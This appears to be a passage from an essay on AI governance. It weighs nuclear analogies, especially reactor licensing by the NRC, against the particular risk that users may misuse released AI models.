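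Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons partly useful for command and control. A US president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that may eventually harm millions of people. But a bomb does its harm directly, whereas much of the harm she fears from AI would come later, when people use a released model for malicious purposes. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful capability that people can use and improve.

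Much of the criticism of nuclear analogies for AI does not apply to reactor licensing. A new Manhattan Project would treat AI as something the country must build before a rival does, whereas licensing decides whether a company's product is safe enough to use. Proposals based on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty mainly concern the spread of weapons between countries. Anyone who worries about leaving a dangerous decision to one person has a reason to support licensing, because it gives an outside body a say.

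With AI as with reactors, people can use a program's importance to justify taking risks with a civilian technology. Harold Vance did this when he voted for the Fermi 1 permit. Condon reports that in September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the US was ahead of China and so would not be "putting on brakes".

David Robinson, by contrast, models the safety culture he calls for on nuclear power plants. AI engineers can adopt plant workers' habits whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

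The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that historical analogies usually comfort people, because the familiar stories have reassuring endings. The analogy with reactor licensing could also give people false comfort, because putting AI developers under the same procedure would not by itself give them the safety record of US reactors.

Gibbons's point about users is the most serious problem for the comparison with power plants. A plant's customers receive electricity and have no access to the reactor, so the NRC does not have to consider what millions of people might do with it. The NRC's rules against theft and sabotage address a few intruders whom guards can keep out. An AI company's customers use the model itself, and some of the most dangerous requests may look much like legitimate ones, a problem with which reactor regulators have little experience.
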